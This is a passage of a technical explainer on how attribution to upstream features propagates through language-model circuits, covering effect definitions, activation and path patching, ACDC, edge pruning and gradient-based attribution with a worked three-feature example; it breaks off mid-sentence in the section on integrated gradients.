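# How attribution to upstream features propagates through circuits in language models

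## Features, circuits and the kinds of effect one feature can have on another

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers learned in training, so its makers cannot look up why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the model's internal activity. They look for *features*, internal quantities that stand for some recognisable property of the text, and for *circuits*, the small parts of the computation that account for a single behaviour. Attribution links the two by assigning each feature a share of the credit for something later in the computation, such as the model's output or the activity of another feature.

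It is easy to attribute an output to a feature that acts on it directly. Many features instead sit early in the computation, or *upstream*, and affect the output only through other features further *downstream*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two similar-looking features for "green" that were both active while a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Only one changed the answer when researchers suppressed it, and the two fed into different downstream features.

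### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, the token's embedding. From then on the model carries one vector for each token position, and every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. It is a plain running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far:

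new residual vector = old residual vector + attention output + MLP output

A layer can only add to the residual stream, so to erase something that an earlier layer put there, it has to add the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Attribution relies heavily on the stream's additive form. Because a later layer takes its input from a sum that includes a term from each earlier layer, it makes sense to ask how much of the input each one contributed.

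Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer consists of several *heads* working in parallel. For every position, a head computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that position and the ones before it. The head then applies the same fixed linear map to the residual vector at each of those positions and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention pattern, which determines which positions the head reads, is separable from the linear map, which determines what it copies from them. When the pattern is held fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear.

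A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the layer's *neurons*, and there are typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. The simplest nonlinear function in common use is ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

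After the last layer, the model rescales the residual vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix. This produces one number, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A final function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, and the token with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

### What counts as a feature

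A feature is a unit of this internal activity that researchers take to stand for one property. Its *activation* is a number that measures how strongly it is present at one token position on one input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) examined a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The feature's highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it looks like a feature for Polish surnames. That label, unlike the activation, is a human guess from examples, as nearly all feature labels are. Features come from three main sources.

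Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are already part of the model and using them involves no approximation. But many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this to *superposition*, the usual explanation, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers disagree about how serious a problem this is for circuit work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard grammar test.

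A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, tries to undo the smearing. It is a learned dictionary of directions that rewrites a vector x from inside the model as a sum in which only a few terms are active. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here the v's are the fixed directions, the f's are the feature activations (never negative, mostly zero), b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the vector missing from the reconstruction. Training rewards both a small error and having few features active. The dictionaries are large. For one small model, Marks and colleagues used 64 features per dimension of the vector they were decomposing.

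A *transcoder* has much the same construction and a different target. An SAE takes a vector and reproduces that vector, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and imitates the layer's output, so it stands in for a step of computation. Each transcoder feature has two learned vectors. The encoder vector fixes how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and the decoder vector, scaled by that activation, is what the feature adds to the output:

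activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec z + b_dec

Transcoder features bridge the MLP's nonlinear step, so the contribution of one feature to another can be computed with simple products. This is the main reason for using them to trace circuits. The change of training target does not seem to make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features, judged them without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample was small and the judges had invented the method, but a large drop in interpretability would have been visible. Transcoders have since grown, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

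### Nodes, edges, circuits and metrics

Any run of a model is a graph of computations from inputs to logits, and a circuit is a small subgraph of it. Like most of the field, Arora and colleagues define the *nodes* as individual units, such as neurons or SAE features, and the *edges* as weighted connections from earlier nodes to later ones. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes, and an edge's weight measures how much the earlier node influences the later one. Nodes and edges can both change with the input, so two sentences may have different circuits.

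Claiming that a circuit accounts for a behaviour requires measuring the behaviour with a number, called the *metric*, which is usually one logit or the difference between two. Marks and colleagues compare the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" and use the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is" as their metric. This equals the difference between the two logits, because converting logits to log probabilities shifts both by the same amount. Taking the difference also cancels any effect that favours both words equally. A feature that makes the model expect a verb, whether singular or plural, raises both logits by the same amount and doesn't change the metric, which is appropriate for studying how the model chooses between singular and plural.

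The circuits that Marks and colleagues found for a harder version of the task show what such a graph looks like. In "The girls that the teacher sees", the verb that follows has to agree with "girls", five words back, and not with "teacher". In the two models they studied, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, some features detect whether a noun is singular or plural. Others detect where the relative clause ends and help carry the subject's number forward to that point. A last group, near the output, promotes one verb form over the other. The noun detectors are clear examples of upstream features, because they belong to a word that comes before the verb.

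Researchers test a node's role by changing its activation and measuring how the metric changes. *Ablation* means setting the activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. The choice matters because an effect is always a comparison between two values of the node. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

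### Direct, mediated and total effect

One feature can affect another in more than one way, and the terms for distinguishing these effects come from the study of causes in medicine and social science. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) uses an old example about a contraceptive pill. People suspected the pill of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. So the pill may raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. The answer to "does the pill cause thrombosis?" therefore depends on whether one means the direct effect alone or both effects combined.

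McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carry the definitions over to transformers. Each starts from an ordinary run of the model and a new value for one node:

- For the *total effect*, set the node to the new value, let everything downstream recompute, and record the change in the output.
- For the *direct effect*, set the node to the new value but hold all the other nodes at the values they had in the ordinary run. Only the node's own link to the output can then carry the change.
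- For the *mediated effect*, do the reverse. Leave the node's own link to the output as it was, and give the nodes in between the values they would have taken after the change.

All three effects are hard to measure in patients, because nobody can both give the same person the drug and withhold it, let alone produce the side effects without the drug. Researchers can compute all three in a model, because they can run it on the same input as often as they like and set any activation to any value.

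The direct effect on a logit is especially easy to compute, because it needs no second run of the model. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and the logits are a linear function of it once the final rescaling factor is held fixed. One can therefore take the vector that a component added to the stream, divide it by the rescaling factor, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get how much that component raised or lowered each token's logit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this technique as direct logit attribution, a generalisation of the logit lens. Its convenience can lead people to treat the direct effect as the measure of a component's importance.

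Direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but Pearl shows that they need not in other systems. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but no aspirin, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, then giving aspirin without the drug has no effect either, so the mediated effect is zero. The total effect is not zero, because the drug and aspirin work in combination. This is less of a problem for effects on logits, because the last step of a transformer is linear apart from the rescaling.

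### A network of three features

A very small network shows how far apart the three measures can come. U and V are upstream features, D is a downstream feature that depends on both, and y is the output. On the input in question U has activation 2 and V has activation 1. The rest follows:

D = ReLU(1.5U − V − 0.5) = ReLU(3 − 1 − 0.5) = 1.5

y = 0·U + 0.5V + 2D = 0 + 0.5 + 3 = 3.5

U excites D and has no direct link to the output. V inhibits D and also has a weak positive direct link to the output. A feature's effect is y with the feature minus y with its activation set to zero.

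Removing U lowers the sum inside the ReLU to −1.5, so D goes to 0 and y drops from 3.5 to 0.5. U's total effect on y is 3. If U is removed but D is held at 1.5, y stays at 3.5, so U's direct effect is 0 and the entire effect passes through D's activation.

Like the contraceptive pill, V raises y directly but lowers it by more through D. With V present, D is 1.5 and y is 3.5. Removing V raises D to 2.5 and y to 5, so V's total effect on y is 3.5 − 5 = −1.5. If D is held at 1.5, removing V lowers y to 3, so the direct effect is +0.5. To find the mediated effect, we keep V's direct link to y and set D to 2.5, the value it would have without V. This raises y to 5.5, so the mediated effect is 3.5 − 5.5 = −2.

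| Feature | Activation | y without it | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| V | 1 | 5 | +0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | +3 | 0 | +3 |

Ranking the features by direct effect would put U last. The direct effects add up to exactly 3.5, the whole output, so the total would not reveal that anything was wrong. But D is inactive without U, and the output without D is 0.5. The ranking is also misleading about V, because it shows a small positive effect for a feature whose removal would raise the output.

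Total effects depend on what else is present, and they do not add up across features. Removing U and V together lowers y by 3.5, to 0, although their separate total effects sum to 1.5. With U already removed, D is inactive and V has nothing to inhibit, so removing V lowers y by 0.5 instead of raising it. The ReLU also limits how much U's removal can change D. The sum inside the ReLU drops by 3, but D can fall only from 1.5 to 0, which is one reason why gradient-based scores for U differ from its total effect.

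Real models show both patterns. McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Early layers behaved like U, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. The very last layers had only direct effects, because almost nothing is downstream of them. In between, removing a layer often did less damage than its direct effect predicted. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers that had been suppressing the favoured token suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these responses compensated for roughly 70 per cent of the damage. Like V, the ablated layers had a positive direct effect and a negative mediated effect, though V's mediated effect is the larger of the two. The study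 treats whole layers as nodes, which are much coarser than features, but direct and total effects can differ for nodes of any size.

### Two meanings of "indirect effect"

The term "indirect effect" appears throughout this literature with two meanings. McGrath and colleagues use it for the mediated effect defined above, while many other papers use it for the node's total effect.

The second usage goes back to Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), who studied gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1 per cent to "he" and 22.4 per cent to "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The edit to the prompt is the cause, and a neuron inside the model is a mediator between the edit and the output. To measure the neuron's contribution, they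 left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes under "man". The resulting change in the ratio is an indirect effect of the edit because it reaches the output through the neuron.

Later authors kept the term "indirect effect" and applied it to the node. Marks and colleagues define a node's indirect effect as the metric with the node set to its value on another prompt, minus the metric on the ordinary run. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Both definitions let everything downstream of the node recompute, and both include the node's direct link to the output and all longer routes. In the three-feature network, D has an indirect effect of size 3 by these definitions and 0 by McGrath's. The terms "total effect" and "mediated effect" avoid the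 ambiguity.

### "Direct" depends on the choice of nodes

Pearl describes a direct effect as one that no other variable in the model mediates, so whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the analyst has chosen to include. If the graph of the small network omits D and shows y as a function of U and V alone, the arithmetic is unchanged, but U now has a direct effect of 3 and V one of −1.5. If someone instead adds a node W = 0.5V on V's own link to the output, V has no direct effect, and its mediated effect becomes −1.5. The total effects of U and V are the same in all three graphs.

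Published graphs differ in whether they treat attention as a node, which changes which effects count as direct. McGrath and colleagues treat attention layers as nodes, so only components at the final token position can affect the prediction directly. Effects from earlier positions must pass through an attention head. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from transcoder features, tokens, error terms and logits, without attention heads. In one example, a model completes the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features on the word "Digital" connect to features for saying a word's first letter, and also connect directly to the output. The graph shows this second connection as direct, but the influence crosses several token positions through attention heads and would count as mediated if the heads were nodes.

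## Measuring an edge by replacing activations

Researchers can test whether a feature's value matters to the output by running the model with that value replaced by another and checking how the output changes. This method is called activation patching, and most other ways of scoring features and connections extend or approximate it.

### Patching one activation

The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect and line up token for token. With the agreement metric m of Marks and colleagues, which rises as the model favours "are" over "is", the clean input x is "The teacher" and the counterfactual input is "The teachers". The procedure follows the general recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give in *How to use and interpret activation patching*:

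1. Run the model on "The teachers" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The teacher" and record the metric, m(x).
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, but overwrite one activation, a, with a_patch, its saved value from "The teachers". Let everything after it recompute.
4. Record the metric again and take the difference.

effect of a = m(x | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x)

The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter has forced the value. Suppose the metric is −3 on "The teacher" and +3 on "The teachers". If overwriting one plural-noun feature moves the metric from −3 to −1, the feature's effect is +2, a third of the difference between the metric's values on the two prompts. This is a total effect because the model recomputes everything downstream of the feature.

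The prompts determine what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation identifies those that register the language. A component that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero, even if the model's output depends on it.

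The result also depends on the direction of the swap. The steps above put counterfactual values into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising puts clean values into a counterfactual run. Suppose a downstream feature needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If A or B is enough by itself, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone doesn't break it.

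Denoising can miss upstream features. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its clean value already reflects what the head did. Restoring only the head doesn't bring back the answer, so denoising misses the head, while noising finds both the head and the neuron.

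Patching is also slow, because every activation needs its own run of the model. Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs.

### From nodes to edges

The residual stream makes it possible to patch a connection and not just a node. The input to a later node i is a sum with one term for each earlier node:

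input to i = y₀ + y₁ + … + yⱼ + …

The edge from j to i is the term yⱼ in the sum that makes up i's input. Patching node j replaces yⱼ in the input of every later node, while patching the edge replaces it only in the input to i.

In the three-feature network from the previous section, let V's counterfactual value be 0. Patching V as a node raises y from 3.5 to 5, a change of +1.5. Patching only the edge from V to the output lowers y to 3, a change of −0.5. Patching only the edge from V to D raises D to 2.5 and y to 5.5, a change of +2. These changes are V's total, direct and mediated effects, with the signs reversed because the patching formula subtracts the ordinary run from the altered one. For U, patching the edge to the output has no effect on y, and patching the edge to D produces the entire effect.

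Patching nodes alone may not show how the components of a circuit are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possibilities for components A, B and C. A may act on C only through B, or A may act on C directly while B reads A and boosts or cancels the signal. Node patching can't distinguish these cases, but patching the edge from A to C can, because it has an effect only in the second.

An edge that ends at the output is easy to patch. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) patches such edges for MLP layers by swapping a layer's output in the residual stream just before the final normalisation, so the swap doesn't affect any later layer. Subtracting this direct effect from the layer's total effect gives the effect mediated by later layers.

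Edges between two internal nodes take more work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* for this purpose. They wanted to know how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" as the next word when a prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to". Their counterfactual prompts had three unrelated names in the same sentence. To measure the edge from a sender to a receiver, they used four runs:

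1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from run 1 and every other attention head frozen at its value from run 2. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that saved input, let everything after it recompute, and read the metric.

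Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. The MLP layers recompute in that run, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct. Someone who treated MLPs as nodes would have to freeze them too.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the logits as the receiver and found that only a few late heads had a large effect. Three of these, the "name movers", copy "Mary" to the output, and two others lower the logit for "Mary". They next used the name movers' queries, the vectors that help decide where a head attends, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that make the name movers attend less to "John". Patching edges into those four led to earlier heads, which detect that "John" has occurred twice. A search for direct effects on the logits would have found only the late heads. The finished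 circuit has 26 heads.

Even an edge patch mixes several paths, because the receiver's changed output spreads to everything after it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ that each add to a residual stream, the network becomes:

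output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run the four x's are equal. Changing only x₃ tests the path that goes through both layers.

Researchers replaced activations to test the standard account of *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In a two-layer model, the paths named in the simplest version of that account explained only 28.2 per cent of what the induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6 per cent. The simple account names real connections but is incomplete, and even the revised set of paths left just over half of the contribution unexplained.

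The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so nobody can test them all in a large model. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) build paths backwards from the output and extend only those whose effect exceeds a threshold. On a shared benchmark, this method almost matched edge patching for GPT-2 small but did much worse than edge patching for the larger Qwen-2.5, probably because the search covered too few of the possible paths.

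### Testing every edge in turn

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which edges to follow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the complete graph and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the counterfactual one, and runs the model. It then compares the output with the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that equals zero when they match. The edge goes for good if

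KL without the edge − KL with the edge < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Edges already removed stay removed while the algorithm tests the next one. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the algorithm is greedy, so it never reconsiders a removal. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC removes the first one it tests because removing it makes no difference, then keeps the second because it has become essential. The order of testing can therefore determine which of them appears in the circuit.

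Each edge takes at least one run to measure, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A graph of heads and MLPs for CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges. The problem is worse for features, since just a thousand active features have almost 500,000 possible pairs.

For most purposes, faster methods have replaced ACDC. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the edge effects at once from gradients, and the *MIB* benchmark (2025) found that gradient-based scores and learned masks were best at locating circuits. ACDC can still be worth using when the circuit has to be small. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran it on models with up to 80,581 edges, using about 736 GPU-hours, to find circuits that copy a token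 from earlier in the prompt. In the larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a leading gradient method kept 2 to 15 per cent.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning replaces the one-by-one search with optimisation. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, leave the model's own weights alone and give every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. Node i then receives a blend of clean values y and counterfactual values ỹ:

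input to i = sum over earlier nodes j of [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

An edge works normally when its mask z is 1 and carries only the counterfactual value when z is 0. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, using an objective with one term that penalizes KL divergence from the full model and another that pushes the masks towards zero. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 determines which edges to keep.

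Because the masks change together, the method can account for interactions between edges, which ACDC cannot do because it tests edges one at a time. On a varied set of the Mary-and-John sentences, it found circuits in GPT-2 small that had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's and matched the model equally closely. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit with about 0.04 per cent of the edges, or roughly 1,500, that matched the full model's performance on a logic task. The method uses more memory, since every node needs its own version of the residual stream. It also only identifies which edges to keep, so measuring how much each one contributes still requires patching it.

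ACDC and edge pruning start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead trains an agent to remove edges and rewards it for preserving the behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found circuits for new ones without a new search.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

All these methods need a value to put in place of the original, and different values answer different questions. Take an invented feature that makes the model expect a verb and adds 2 to the logit of "is" for each unit of activation. Its activation is 4 on "The teacher", 4 on "The teachers", and 3 on average over some reference set of sentences. With the logit of "is" as the metric, the three kinds of ablation give three results:

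| Replacement | New activation | Change in the metric | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −8 | How much does the output depend on the feature being present at all? |
| Mean | 3 | −2 | How much depends on its value here differing from its usual value? |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 0 | Does it carry the difference between the two prompts? |

Setting an activation to zero has a much clearer meaning for a dictionary feature, which is inactive on most tokens, than for an attention head. Wang and colleagues point out that later nodes may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used the mean over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar of the sentence but removed the information about which name occurred twice.

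Counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation, has the advantage that the replacement is a value the model produces on some input. It is the usual choice when suitable pairs of prompts exist, but not always the right one. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where it did badly with counterfactual values but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for a finished circuit also depend on the type of ablation.

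### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and let the nodes inside recompute. Write m(C) for the average metric with only circuit C intact, m(M) for the full model, and m(∅) for the model with every node ablated. Marks and colleagues define:

faithfulness of C = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's metric, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Completeness is measured by applying the same formula to M \ C, the part of the model outside the circuit. The ideal value is then 0, because if the circuit is complete, the rest of the model can't perform the task.

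The three-feature network gives a small example. With zero ablation, m(M) is 3.5 and m(∅) is 0.

| Circuit C | m(C) | Faithfulness of C | m(M \ C) | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, V, D | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U, D | 5 | 1.43 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| V, D | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit of V and D contains both features with a direct effect on the output, yet it recovers only 14 per cent of the metric because D cannot activate without U. Its completeness score is still perfect, because U has no effect without D. A good score on one measure is therefore weak evidence without the other. The circuit of U and D recovers more than the full metric because it leaves out V's inhibition of D.

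Wang and colleagues' original definitions were different. They measured faithfulness as the plain gap between the full model's logit difference, 3.56, and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. Their completeness test was stricter than the later one. It required that removing any set of nodes K from both the circuit and the model should leave the two performing alike:

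incompleteness for K = |m(C \ K) − m(M \ K)|

The test can detect redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. If a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but removing that copy from both disables the circuit and leaves the model working. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task looked complete when K was chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference.

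Newer benchmarks judge a circuit over a range of sizes instead of at one chosen size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses two such scores. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. The second is the distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. A circuit that overshoots, like U and D, improves the first score but worsens the second.

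Feature circuits do well for their size by the ratio definition. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit, which contains the most upstream features, out of this evaluation because early features often respond to specific words, and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuit.

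## Estimating effects with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every node or edge, so it is too slow for graphs with thousands of features. Researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the metric changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all activations. However, the estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and several of the worst errors occur at nodes near the input.

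### Gradient times change in activation

Patching moves one activation from its clean value, a_clean, to its value on the counterfactual prompt, a_patch, and records the change in the metric m. If m were a straight-line function of the activation, nobody would have to run the model again to find that change, because it would equal the slope of the line times the distance moved. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced, treats the model as if this were true around the clean run:

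estimated effect of a = (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, meaning that it keeps the slope and ignores all curvature. For a vector, such as a head's output, one multiplies the entries pairwise and adds up the products. The procedure takes three passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save those activations too.
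3. Run a backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt and save the gradient at each activation.

The backward pass is the same algorithm that computes gradients during training. It starts at the metric and works towards the input, using the chain rule to get each node's gradient from the gradients of the nodes that read from it. It computes all the later gradients before it reaches the earliest ones, so a single pass covers every node. Each score then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, which brings the total to roughly four forward passes however many nodes there are. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for the GPT-2 XL example, which would otherwise take 120,000 runs.

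In the three-feature network, y = 0.5V + 2D, so the gradient at D is 2. U affects y only through D, which rises by 1.5 for each unit of U, so the gradient at U is 2 × 1.5 = 3. V affects y both directly and through D, and its gradient is the sum of the two effects, 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5. Because the gradient includes indirect effects, attribution patching estimates a feature's total effect, and a feature like U can get a high score without directly affecting the output.

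Linear estimates can also be added within a layer. The score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores, and the score of a head over a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores across layers would double count, because an early node's score already includes its effect on the output through later nodes. Nanda found the approximation reasonably accurate for small activations, such as the output of one head, but poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch makes too large a change for a linear estimate. Nanda recommends using the scores to pick out candidates and then running the actual patches on them.

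### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues score edges with the same three passes. The edge from u to v is the term that u adds to the sum at v's input. Changing that term by some amount changes the whole sum by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to the term equals the gradient with respect to v's input, which the backward pass has already produced. With z for u's output on the clean prompt and z′ for its output on the counterfactual prompt:

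estimated effect of the edge u → v = (z′ − z) · (gradient of m at the input of v)

In the three-feature network, with zero as the replacement, an edge's score is the sender's contribution times the gradient at the receiver's input. As before, an effect is the output with the feature minus the output without it. The gradient at D's input is 2. U contributes 3 to that input, so the edge from U to D has a score of 6. V contributes −1, so its edge to D has a score of −2. V's edge to the output has a score of 0.5. The scores of V's two edges sum to −1.5, which equals its node score.

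*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes another way to score a node, by summing the absolute values of the scores of all edges that touch it. Strong edges with opposite signs then can't cancel out and make the node look unimportant, but the sum no longer estimates the effect of removing the node.

Syed and colleagues built each circuit by averaging the absolute edge scores over many prompt pairs and keeping the highest-scoring edges. They judged these circuits by how well they matched ones that earlier researchers had found by hand. Edge attribution patching did better than ACDC on two tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and completing a range of years. ACDC did better on a third, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function.

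The scores were poor estimates. On the Python task they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real patching effects and, judging by the line of best fit, were about twice as large as they should have been. The method presumably works because it ranks enough of the important edges near the top, even when it gets the size of their effects wrong.

A single cut-off also tends to favour edges near the output. On the Mary-and-John sentences, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.28 for edges leaving the name movers and 0.39 for edges leaving the heads that lower the logit for "Mary". Edges leaving the heads further upstream, which detect the repeated name and pass that information on, had standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.10 and average scores close to zero. Lowering the cut-off enough to include these edges also includes more irrelevant ones.

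KL divergence from the clean run, the metric Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC, doesn't work for these gradient estimates. It is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

### When the slope at one point misleads

U's score in the three-feature network is its activation times its gradient, 2 × 3 = 6, but ablating U lowers y by only 3. The slope of 3 is correct at the clean input but doesn't hold all the way down to U = 0. With V at 1, D is ReLU(1.5U − 1.5), which reaches zero when U falls to 1. So y drops by 3 as U falls from 2 to 1, then stays constant as U falls from 1 to 0. The gradient estimate applies the same slope over the whole range, as if D could become negative.

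Syed and colleagues found the same shape in the Python task. One edge had a score that was far too high, and as they moved it gradually from its clean value to its counterfactual one, the metric changed quickly at first and then flattened out. The other badly overestimated edges they examined behaved similarly, and all of them started from the token and position embeddings, at the beginning of the model.

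The estimate can also be too low. Suppose U is 0 and V is 1 in the ordinary run, and we want to estimate the effect of raising U to 2. D is off, so a small change in U has no effect on y. The gradient is therefore 0 and so is the estimate, but the true change is +3. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) describes this as the general weakness of the first-order score, which is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, regardless of how much the activation matters. This is the worse mistake for researchers looking for upstream features, because they can catch an inflated score by real patching but are unlikely to check a node that scored zero.

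### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 to score the inputs of a network, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. For U, the gradient is 3 as U falls from 2 to 1 and 0 as it falls from 1 to 0, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying this by the total change of 2 gives 3, which is the ablation effect. In practice, one estimates the average from a few points on the path. Ten evenly spaced activations (0.2, 0.4, …, 2.0) give exactly 3. Five evenly spaced activations give 3.6, because three of the five lie where D is on.

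Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the whole input. Words can't be mixed, but their embeddings can, so the model can run on an embedding that is, say, two-fifths of the way from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. With N such steps:

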